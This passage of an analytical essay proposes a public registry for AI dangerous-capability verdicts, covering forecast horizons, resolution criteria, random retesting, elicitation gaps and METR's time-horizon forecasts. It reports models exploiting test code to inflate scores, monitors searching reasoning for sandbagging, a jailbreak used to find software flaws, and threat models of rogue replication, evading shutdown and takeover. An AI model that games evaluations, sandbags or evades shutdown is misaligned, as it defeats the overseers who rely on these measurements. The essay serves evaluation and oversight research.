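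Without a horizon, a below-threshold call can never be confirmed as correct, because someone might always elicit more capability next year. The probability is also meaningless without one. A 5% chance that someone will demonstrate the capability within six months is a much weaker assurance than a 5% chance over three years. Evaluators would probably prefer short horizons, which leave less time to try better methods, so the registry should set a minimum.

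Resolution criteria describe what would prove the call wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what higher score would have put it above. In the exercise behind that verdict, teams wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans written with Opus 5.5. Yet no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could have committed in advance to a criterion such as "two independent panels give a plan at least 6 out of 10". Biologists might object that a feasibility score is a poor proxy for making a weapon, but it would be better to settle that before anyone knows the score.

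### Signatures and revisions

An entry would have to name its signer, because any error goes on the signer's record. METR drafted its summary of the Mythos 5.2 evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. If the summary proves wrong, METR might blame the edits, and Anthropic might point out that METR approved the final text. Responsibility would be clearer if each organization made its own entry with its own probability, especially when they disagree.

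Evaluators should be free to change their minds, but the registry should add each revision with a date and keep the original. Otherwise an evaluator could cut a 95% to 50% shortly before the horizon and appear to have been cautious all along. System cards only partly meet this standard. Two days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected their card and added a changelog. One correction concerned elicitation, because Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort rather than "max". The changelog is good practice, but a reader with only the new card must rely on Anthropic's description of what changed.

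Securities filings are a better model because each version remains a separate, dated document. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public filing to sell shares, on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and 10. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, could therefore compare three versions of one paragraph. In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the third version, it removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding its AI research threshold.

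### Two statements about one threshold

Anthropic made that last change because it had reached a new determination. On November 9, it wrote in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had determined that "we have met this threshold". It attributed the new determination to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than to what it had observed from current models.

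Zinner quotes both statements and notes that they can both be true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two routes to the threshold. The first is a model that could replace the company's research staff, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to this.

The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what two would have brought at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

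Testers can investigate the first route by giving Mythos 5.2 research tasks. Retesting the model cannot settle the second, which depends on Anthropic's staff, computing power and every model it uses, including ones it has not yet built. The two statements therefore need separate entries. Italics below mark invented details, including both probabilities.

| Field | Entry 1: a model | Entry 2: a company's progress |
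|---|---|---|
| Date of judgment | November 9, 2026 | November 10, 2026 |
| Subject | Claude Mythos 5.2, *release version, with a hash of the weights* | Anthropic's research, including unreleased models |
| Capability and threat | Doing AI researchers' work; *people lose control of AI development* | Doubling the pace of AI progress; *same threat* |
| Threshold | Policy version 3.4, replacement route | Policy version 3.4, doubling route |
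| Claim | The model cannot replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | *Over the next 12 months*, progress will be at least twice the baseline, with AI responsible for a substantial part |
| Elicitation | *Up to $1 million of computing, including fine-tuning* | None, because the claim is not about a single model; *Anthropic lists the trends and forecasts it used* |
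| Assumptions | *The sampled work is typical of what the staff do* | *The baseline is accurate; extra staff and computing do not explain most of the speedup* |
| Probability that the claim is true | *92%* | *70%* |
| Horizon | *November 9, 2027* | *November 10, 2027* |
| Resolution criteria | *Wrong if an outside assessor gets the model to complete 90% of a random sample of staff projects at no more than the staff's cost* | *Right if an outside assessor with internal access puts the factor at 2 or more; void if Anthropic deliberately slows its research* |
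| Signature | *A named Anthropic officer* | *A named Anthropic officer* |
| Revisions | None | None |

Entry 2 required more rewriting because Anthropic's determination, taken literally, is correct if the company expects a doubling, whether or not one happens. The entry restates that expectation as a forecast that can turn out to be wrong. Zinner points out that in the filing Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so anyone outside the company would have to guess the time horizon.

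The clause about slowing down is needed because an alarming forecast can prevent its own test, a problem that also affects Abaluck's tripwire. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If Anthropic did so, the doubling might not happen, but that would not be evidence that the forecast was bad.

The factor of 2 also needs a rule for close results. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July 15 models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. With estimates this close, the ruling could depend on rounding. The assessor might instead be asked to judge whether the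 true factor is more likely than not to be at least 2.

The assessor would need access to Anthropic's internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outsider with only the published material could not rule on Entry 2 with much confidence.

Separate entries also clarify what Anthropic's critics are disputing. Mowshowitz objected to the verdict on Mythos 5.2 and cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns the company's pace, so it supports Entry 2, on which Anthropic had by then reached a similar view. It is much weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 could replace the staff. Mowshowitz's frustration is still understandable. Someone who read only the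 system card would have learned that the model was below the threshold and that Anthropic planned to publish more about acceleration, but not that the company would tell investors the next day that it had met the threshold.

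## How could anyone tell later whether a call was right?

No number of failed attempts to demonstrate a capability can prove that a below-threshold call was right, because a single later success could prove it wrong. A registry therefore needs a rule about how hard people must search for the capability before it accepts a call. If they didn't search hard, a good score is only weak evidence that the calls were accurate.

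### What a failed retest is worth

A retest that finds no dangerous capability is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that existed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a call of "no dangerous capability" is wrong, and a retest would expose 70% of wrong calls. If the retest finds nothing, the chance that the call is wrong falls to (0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90), or about 3%. If the retest would expose only 20% of wrong calls, the chance falls only to about 8%.

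Retesters rarely know this detection rate, but they can estimate it by searching for something known to be there. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of a set of artificial examples. A registry could similarly give retesters a model that another team has already shown to have the capability, without telling them so. The resulting rate would probably be too high, since capabilities that someone has already found are likely to be easier to find.

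Demonstrations need checking too, because a model can appear to succeed by cheating. In the same evaluation, METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. A registry should have a second team reproduce the success before marking a call wrong.

A registry would need at least three possible rulings: the call was wrong, it survived a specified retest, or nobody tested it. If untested calls counted as correct, an evaluator could get a perfect record by making its models hard to retest.

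### Five ways to reach a ruling

| Method | How it can wrongly clear a call | How it can wrongly condemn a call |
|---|---|---|
| Re-elicitation at a fixed date and budget | The budget is too small, or the testers lack the right skills | New tools do the work, rather than the model |
| Retests of open-weight models | Nobody tries the dangerous task | Someone's fine-tuning data supplies the missing ability |
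| Real incidents | Attackers don't try, fail for other reasons or go unnoticed | Investigators overstate the model's part in an attack |
| The developer's own reclassification | The developer has little reason to reopen an old verdict | The developer raises the rating as a precaution, without new evidence |
| An expert panel | The experts share the evaluator's assumptions | The experts judge with hindsight |

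Re-elicitation is the best default because a registry can fix the date, the budget and the testers' qualifications in advance. But testers need access to the old model, preferably a version without trained refusals, so developers would have to keep the weights of retired models and let testers use them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep a copy. But the error rate for open-weight models may not apply to closed ones, which often come from companies that test differently.

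Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but they are rare and may come years too late. A developer's later reclassification of an old model is another source of evidence, and the registry spends nothing to get it. But developers sometimes treat a model as having reached a threshold because they are unsure whether it has, as OpenAI did with Astra in biology. A reclassification should therefore count only if the developer cites evidence about what the old model can do.

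Some calls will need an expert panel because nobody can safely run the real test. To limit hindsight bias, the registry could withhold the original verdict and ask each expert for the probability that a competent team could have obtained the capability within the entry's budget. It might mark the call wrong if the median is above 90%, let it stand if the median is below 10%, and otherwise leave it unresolved. Many calls would remain unresolved, but forcing a ruling on each would make the record look more informative than it is.

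### Why retests should be random

People tend to retest the models they are suspicious of, which distorts the measured error rate. Suppose a registry holds 100 below-threshold calls, 10 of which are wrong, and a retest always exposes a wrong call. Testers are suspicious of 20 of the calls, including 8 of the wrong ones. If they retest only those 20, they find an error rate of 40%. If the registry then assumes that the other 80 calls are correct, it gets a rate of 8% instead of the true 10%, because two of the wrong calls were never retested.

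Random retesting removes this bias because suspicion no longer affects which calls get checked. Testers who pick 20 of the 100 calls at random will find two errors on average, which matches the true rate of 10%. A single sample can still mislead, because about one in ten would contain no wrong calls.

Testers would do better to check all 20 suspicious calls and 20 of the other 80, chosen at random. Each error in the random group would count four times, because testers would check only one in four of the 80. On average, this also gives the correct total of 10 errors, with 8 from the suspicious calls and 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the rest. In this example, the estimated error rate would be 8% or 12% about 94% of the time.

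METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a version of this bias. METR reviewed many failed runs and found seven tasks that seemed flawed. Dropping them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures. A flawed task can also let a model pass when it shouldn't, and a reviewer who looks only at failures won't find those cases. METR's separate search for cheating would have caught some of them.

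In January 2026, METR released a new version of its test suite and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old one. It left models out because they were no longer public, needed different software, or had been far behind the best models when they came out. These are sensible reasons, but they mean that the changes in the 14 estimates may not be typical of the other 19 models, which included GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

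Random selection would work only if developers couldn't refuse a retest. Otherwise, they would have the most reason to refuse when they expected the model to do well.

### Could the model do it then?

When a retest finds a capability that the first test didn't, either the evaluator missed something or the tools have improved. The choice of tools can change the result a great deal even at a single date. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, but at less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, although the tasks were not exactly the same.

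Testers can separate the two explanations by running old and new tools on the same model. METR did this when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks with both tools. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only o3 and GPT-4o showed statistically significant differences, and both did better with Vivaria. METR concluded that the new software explained a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

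When assessing a dangerous capability, testers should also give the new tools to a weaker model. If the weaker model succeeds too, the tools probably account for much of the success. This check matters most when the tools include a newer AI model that plans the task or corrects mistakes.

Prompting methods are a harder case. Chan pointed out that people discovered chain-of-thought prompting only after GPT-3's release. Anyone could have typed such a prompt on the first day, but nobody knew it would help. An evaluator who missed the resulting abilities would not have been careless. Yet an attacker who learned the method later could have used it on the same model, so the public would have been less safe than the evaluator thought.

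A registry could therefore distinguish two kinds of wrong call. A call would be "wrong at the time" if a retester succeeded within the budget using methods that were public when the evaluator made the call. It would be "overtaken" if a retester needed later methods but still succeeded before the horizon. Both would count against the entry's probability, since a horizon should allow for new methods. But an evaluator whose calls are often wrong at the time needs better tests, while one whose calls are often overtaken should allow more for future progress.

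### METR's forecast from November 2025

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is useful for trying out these rules because it contains a dated, numerical forecast and a separate conclusion about risk. METR first measured the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. To do this, it ran the model on tasks with known or estimated human completion times and fitted a curve relating task length to success rate. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes.

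METR then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It projected each sample forward from a starting date 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

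This gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other projection methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it used 20 hours in its risk assessment. (Some copies of the report say "604 days" instead of 60 days because the mark for footnote 4 runs into the number. With a 604-day head start, even a seven-month doubling time would put the central projection above 30 hours, which is more than the upper bound.)

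METR judged that models with time horizons under 20 hours were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold and very unlikely to be able to acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own ("rogue replication"). These were the two dangers it was concerned about, and it concluded that the risk of AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the six months was "very low" if progress stayed on trend. It also warned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

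### Whose models count?

Whether the bound held depends first on which models the forecast covered. METR lists its later measurements of public models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports two figures for GPT-5.4, because the result depended on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited the test code.

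| Model | Time horizon | Above 13 h 25 min? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | About 5.9 hours | No |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), exploits counted as failures | 5.7 hours | No |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), exploits counted as successes | 13 hours | No, but close |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | No measurement as of May 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), first estimate | About 14.5 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), corrected in March 2026 | About 12 hours | No |
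| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), early version | At least 16 hours | Yes |

Every measurement in the table is consistent with the bound if only OpenAI's public models count, but Mythos Preview exceeded it if every developer's models count. The narrower reading seems right, because METR based the projection on OpenAI's models and named OpenAI in its conclusion. But METR wrote of "AI systems in the next 6 months" when explaining what the projection implied, and someone who read only that sentence could reasonably mark the forecast wrong.

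They would also need a rule about which date counts. METR added Mythos Preview to its list on May 8, after April but within six months of the forecast, though Anthropic had published the model's system card in April. A ruling should depend on when the model existed, because otherwise an evaluator could protect a forecast by taking longer to measure the model.

OpenAI's unreleased models are a bigger problem. METR wanted to bound what OpenAI "might reach", and the 60-day allowance makes sense only if internal models count. But outsiders usually can't measure those models. METR doesn't measure every public model either, and it tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. The lack of a published measurement above the bound is therefore weak evidence that no OpenAI model exceeded it.

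GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this could matter. METR (2026) published its evaluation of that OpenAI model on June 26. By METR's own 60-day allowance, OpenAI could have been using a similar model in late April. METR found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs:

- **Counted as failures**, which is METR's standard method: 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
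- **Discarded:** 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- **Counted as successes:** more than 270 hours.

The bound holds under the standard method and fails under the other two. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If internal models count, the fairest ruling is "unresolved".

### Which version of the measure?

METR also changed the measure after making the forecast. In January 2026, it expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53 of the existing tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

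METR's old series ends in November 2025, so GPT-5.4 has no published result on the scale METR used for its bound. A registry could try to convert the bound to the new scale. Raising it by 11%, the increase for Opus 4.5, gives about 15 hours, while raising it by 55%, the increase for GPT-5, gives about 21. GPT-5.4 is below both figures, but Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" is clearly above only the lower one.

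A change that raised every estimate by the same percentage would cause little trouble, because the registry could raise the bound to match. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) describes a change close to this. METR bases its human completion times on successful attempts. Also accounting for failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47%, but no variation in the analysis changes the doubling time by as much as 10%. The January revision was harder to handle because it raised some estimates and lowered others.

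The March 2026 correction fixed a mistake in regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random variation too closely. By Metavert's figures, it lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, which was above METR's bound, to about 12 hours, which was below it. If Anthropic's models had counted, a registry that ruled in February would have had to reverse its ruling in March. A registry should therefore leave time for corrections before making a ruling final.

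Even the corrected estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In a January note for METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors wrote that "Time horizon is not precise". METR (2026) estimated in March that other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. A 35% cut would reduce a 16-hour estimate to 10.4 hours, below the original bound.

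The main cause of this uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Many of the human times are also guesses, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least 8 hours.

METR might have foreseen this problem when it made the forecast. To check how high its old suite could measure, it had combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This composite model had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven flawed tasks, and METR said both figures were biased upward. METR therefore lacked good evidence that its tests could measure a model at the bound it set, 13 hours 25 minutes. A registry should check that the tests can measure a model at the forecast's bound before accepting the forecast.

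Cotra's own forecast has the same weakness. On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March 5, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, but doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to find out. METR added much longer tasks in its latest revision, on November 20, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

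Doubling a model's time horizon may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated its growth rate partly from models that had passed through the easier range, so its bound may have been too high for the harder one. If so, a model that stayed below the bound is weaker evidence that METR forecasts well.

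An evaluator who replaces a test should have to run both versions on some of the same models, chosen partly at random, while forecasts based on the old version are still open. The registry could then apply a conversion rule it had fixed in advance, but it should void the entry if the two versions ranked the models very differently.

### The bound and the risk verdict

METR's conclusion about risk needs its own ruling, because it could be right even if the bound was wrong. METR argued that a tenfold speedup would require nearly full automation of engineering. If reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand, engineers can't become ten times as fast, however quickly the AI writes. A model with a time horizon of 14 hours would exceed the bound but still fail about half the time on tasks of that length, so its work would need plenty of review.

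Models also tend to do worse in real work than on tidy tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's measure with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR-based estimates from scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios may not be reliable. But even a much smaller gap would let a model exceed the bound without coming close to automating research.

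Conversely, a company might greatly accelerate research by running many agents in parallel, even if no single agent could reliably finish a 13-hour task. METR acknowledged that models could also contribute to a takeover in other ways, such as sabotaging work at an AI company.

METR has since reached a risk verdict without a usable time horizon, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. In June it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. If OpenAI allowed enough access, a registry could check the November 2025 verdict by asking whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at OpenAI. METR asked the same question about Anthropic when it reviewed Claude Opus 5.5.

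The available evidence suggests that METR was right about the tenfold speedup. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for a different company, and benchmark progress is not the same as researchers' speed. Still, if the pace of progress at Anthropic had not quite doubled by the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's researchers were probably not working ten times as fast that spring. Models also remained weak at some of the judgment that research requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

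METR's exception for a break in the trend complicates any ruling. If OpenAI's models had greatly exceeded the bound, METR could have replied that the trend had broken and its forecast no longer applied. METR recognized a related problem in its earlier report on GPT-5, which defined "incremental" progress by how much capability improved. It said that future forecasts should refer to inputs such as time or computing power, to avoid circularity. An entry could, for example, void the forecast if OpenAI trains a model with more than ten times the computing power used for its predecessor. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would be harder to define, and it might be better to count a forecast that fails because of one as a miss.

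It is still unclear whether METR was right about rogue replication. Its claim was about what OpenAI's models could do, so the absence of a known escape by May 2026 does not show that the claim was right. To check it, someone would have to run a realistic test in which the most capable OpenAI model from that period tried to obtain money and computers in a contained environment while people tried to shut it down.

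## How often have evaluators underestimated what models can do?

Evaluators have repeatedly underestimated how well models can do on particular tests, sometimes by a factor of two and once by a factor of twenty. It is much less clear how often they have reached the wrong verdict, because later evidence bears on only a handful of public findings that a model was below a dangerous-capability threshold. None of those findings was clearly wrong, although one from August 2026 may have been.

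The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what the same model can do when someone gets more out of it. A large gap doesn't necessarily make the evaluator's verdict wrong, because the verdict is only about whether the model is above or below a threshold. If a model is far below, an evaluator can miss most of its ability and still be right, but the same gap could reverse the verdict on a model close to the threshold.

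### How far scores fell short

The best-documented underestimate comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that Meta released in 2024. Each test gave a model the code of a small program and asked for an input that would trigger a flaw in it. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning or running anything. On the tests involving a type of flaw called "buffer overflow", OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense "in their present states".

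Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the tests again. They let the models reason at length, browse the code, run scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked automatically whether each attempt had worked. They also repeated Meta's original method, so the effect of the tools can be separated from the effect of extra attempts:

| Model | Meta's method, 1 attempt | Meta's method, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 20 attempts |
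|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from tools and room to reason. It found only partial solutions in twenty attempts with Meta's method, but with the tools it scored 0.71 in a single attempt and reached a perfect score within ten.

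GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly benefited from the tools, which suggests that the tools weren't solving the problems on their own. But this comparison may itself understate what GPT-3.5 Turbo could do. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a flaw and exploit it, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Part of the rise on another group of tests, "advanced memory corruption", came from a flaw in the tests. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 when retested with tools and 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the test programs had an easy way to crash that Meta hadn't intended. With that removed, the model scored 0.55 with tools and 0.12 with Meta's method. The gap is still large, so Meta's method underestimated the model, but the retest score of 0.76 was too high.

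The result is now a standard example of poor testing, and some details have changed in the retelling. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, describes it as Meta getting low scores from its own models. Meta ran the tests, but the model that went from 5% to 100% was OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman also reports that in the next version, CyberSecEval 3, Meta listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

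### When the scoring makes the difference

Another often-cited gap is harder to interpret. METR's RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research problems. The code that a model starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. Anthropic used modified versions of four of the problems to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. The model averaged 0.24, and its predecessor, an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.21. But Stein-Perlman points out that METR had already got 0.51 from the predecessor on the same four problems, which is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's result and about ten times the difference between the two models.

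Anthropic wrote that its infrastructure differed from METR's and that the scores were "not directly comparable". Stein-Perlman thinks Anthropic should have explained how much of the difference came from weaker elicitation. The complaint is fair, but Stein-Perlman hadn't investigated how METR calculated its scores, which seemed complicated. Anthropic also ran one task only four times, although results varied a lot between runs. The gap is probably real, but nobody has published a breakdown of its causes.

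Even within one run, the score depends on when the tester measures it. On a different Anthropic task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once made a training program more than seven times as fast, while the expert solution made it about four times as fast. The model then broke its own work and finished with a program slower than the original. A tester would have called the run superhuman if they recorded its best result, but a failure if they recorded its final one.

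Google's RE-Bench results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. Google initially reported a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, which raised the average to 0.73 (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025). Google still concluded that the model was below all of the company's thresholds.

Whether a model's best result or its average result is more useful depends on whether the user can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Someone who asks a model to make a program run faster can try twenty times, measure each version and keep the fastest. But a user who wants a plan in a field they don't understand may be unable to choose between twenty plans, so the average is a better guide to how much the model would help them.

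Whether evaluators count a model's average success rate or the problems it solves at least once in several tries can affect the verdict. On 42 hard software problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of 23%, well below the 50% that Anthropic had set as its marker. Anthropic had previously planned to count a problem as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Under that rule, the model would pass about 93% of the problems if it had a 23% chance on each, but only 23% if it always solved the same ones and never solved the others. The average alone can't distinguish these cases, so an entry should include both the average and the share of problems solved at least once in ten tries.

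### What a model owes to its tools

Better tools do not always reveal ability that the model had all along. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws in a program and searched for them with a very small model of 1.2 billion parameters. The model found all nine when it had a set of hand-built security tools around it. Without the tools, it found none by a strict standard that required the program to crash, and two by a looser standard that only required the model to point to the right line of code.

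In this case, most of the ability seems to have come from the tools. An evaluator who judged that the model alone could not find such flaws would have been right, even though anyone who combined it with the tools could find them all. An entry would have to specify whether it was about the model alone or the model with the tools.

For larger models, the choice of scaffolding still matters a lot. Riegler and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who tested publicly ranked scaffolds with the same model on 89 computing tasks and found success rates from about 20% to 80%. METR found much smaller differences when it moved its tests from Vivaria to Inspect. But METR was comparing two carefully built general-purpose setups, so its figures are more like the difference between two competent testers than between a careless tester and a determined one.

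The number of attempts has a more predictable effect. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a corporate network that no earlier model had completed, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no successes would have been about 3%.

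None of these comparisons involved fine-tuning the large models for the dangerous task. Anyone with a model's weights can do that, so the gaps for open-weight models could be larger than these figures.

### Tests that make models look too dangerous

Riegler and colleagues also found overestimates. They used a group of small models to make 225 attempts to get harmful answers out of each of two larger models, and an AI grader judged which attempts succeeded. The grader counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but one of the researchers read all of those answers and found no usable harmful content. The same review lowered the rate for GPT-4o from 61% to 46%.

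One person read all the responses, only once, so the 0% rate for Claude may be too low. Two automated graders that used a stricter published rubric put it at 5% and 12%. Another limitation is that the experiment measured how well the models refused, while a capability threshold concerns what they can do. But evaluators often use AI graders for capability tests too, and a grader that mistakes a well-organized refusal for a useful answer would distort those results.

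Governments can make a similar mistake. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government acted because someone had used a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, to find software flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in saying so, said that other public models could find those flaws without a jailbreak. If so, the government had treated a widespread ability as special to two models. The government lifted the restriction about three weeks later, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them very strong. That judgment doesn't establish how much the jailbreak had added.

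### Old models in new papers

Readers can also underestimate AI because much published research is about outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) collected 18,574 academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

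The models in the median paper were about 10.5 points behind the best publicly available model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points. The lag has been growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with full text available said when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the date for most of the others. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median lag was only 3.5 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful about choosing a model, so the true lag for the whole literature could be between that figure and the estimate for all the papers.

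About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether the researchers had turned reasoning on. Omissions like this matter because small shortfalls can compound. If a test falls short in nine independent ways, and each preserves 95% of the model's ability, the test captures about 63% of that ability, or 39% if each preserves 90%. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that the factors aren't independent, since a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

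The audit doesn't show that any paper reached a false conclusion, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models, which might have failed them as well. The lag also affects developers' own determinations less, because developers normally test their newest model. It matters more for the people who would check those determinations. If an expert panel relied on the academic literature to decide what a 2026 model could do, much of its evidence would be about weaker systems.

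### How often was the verdict wrong?

Estimating an error rate requires determinations that have a public date and some later evidence about whether they were right, and few qualify. METR has examined two of them in detail, both about automated research at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February 2026 argument about Claude Opus 4.6. METR accepted the conclusion but objected to Anthropic's staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

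The table lists that case and seven others. The last column is a judgment based on public evidence. Nobody has retested these models at the fixed date and budget that a registry would require.

| Determination | Later evidence | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the threshold, or unlikely to be dangerous** | | |
| Meta, 2024: language models are unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense | Glazunov and Brand got far higher scores but still thought the models needed substantial progress | Probably |
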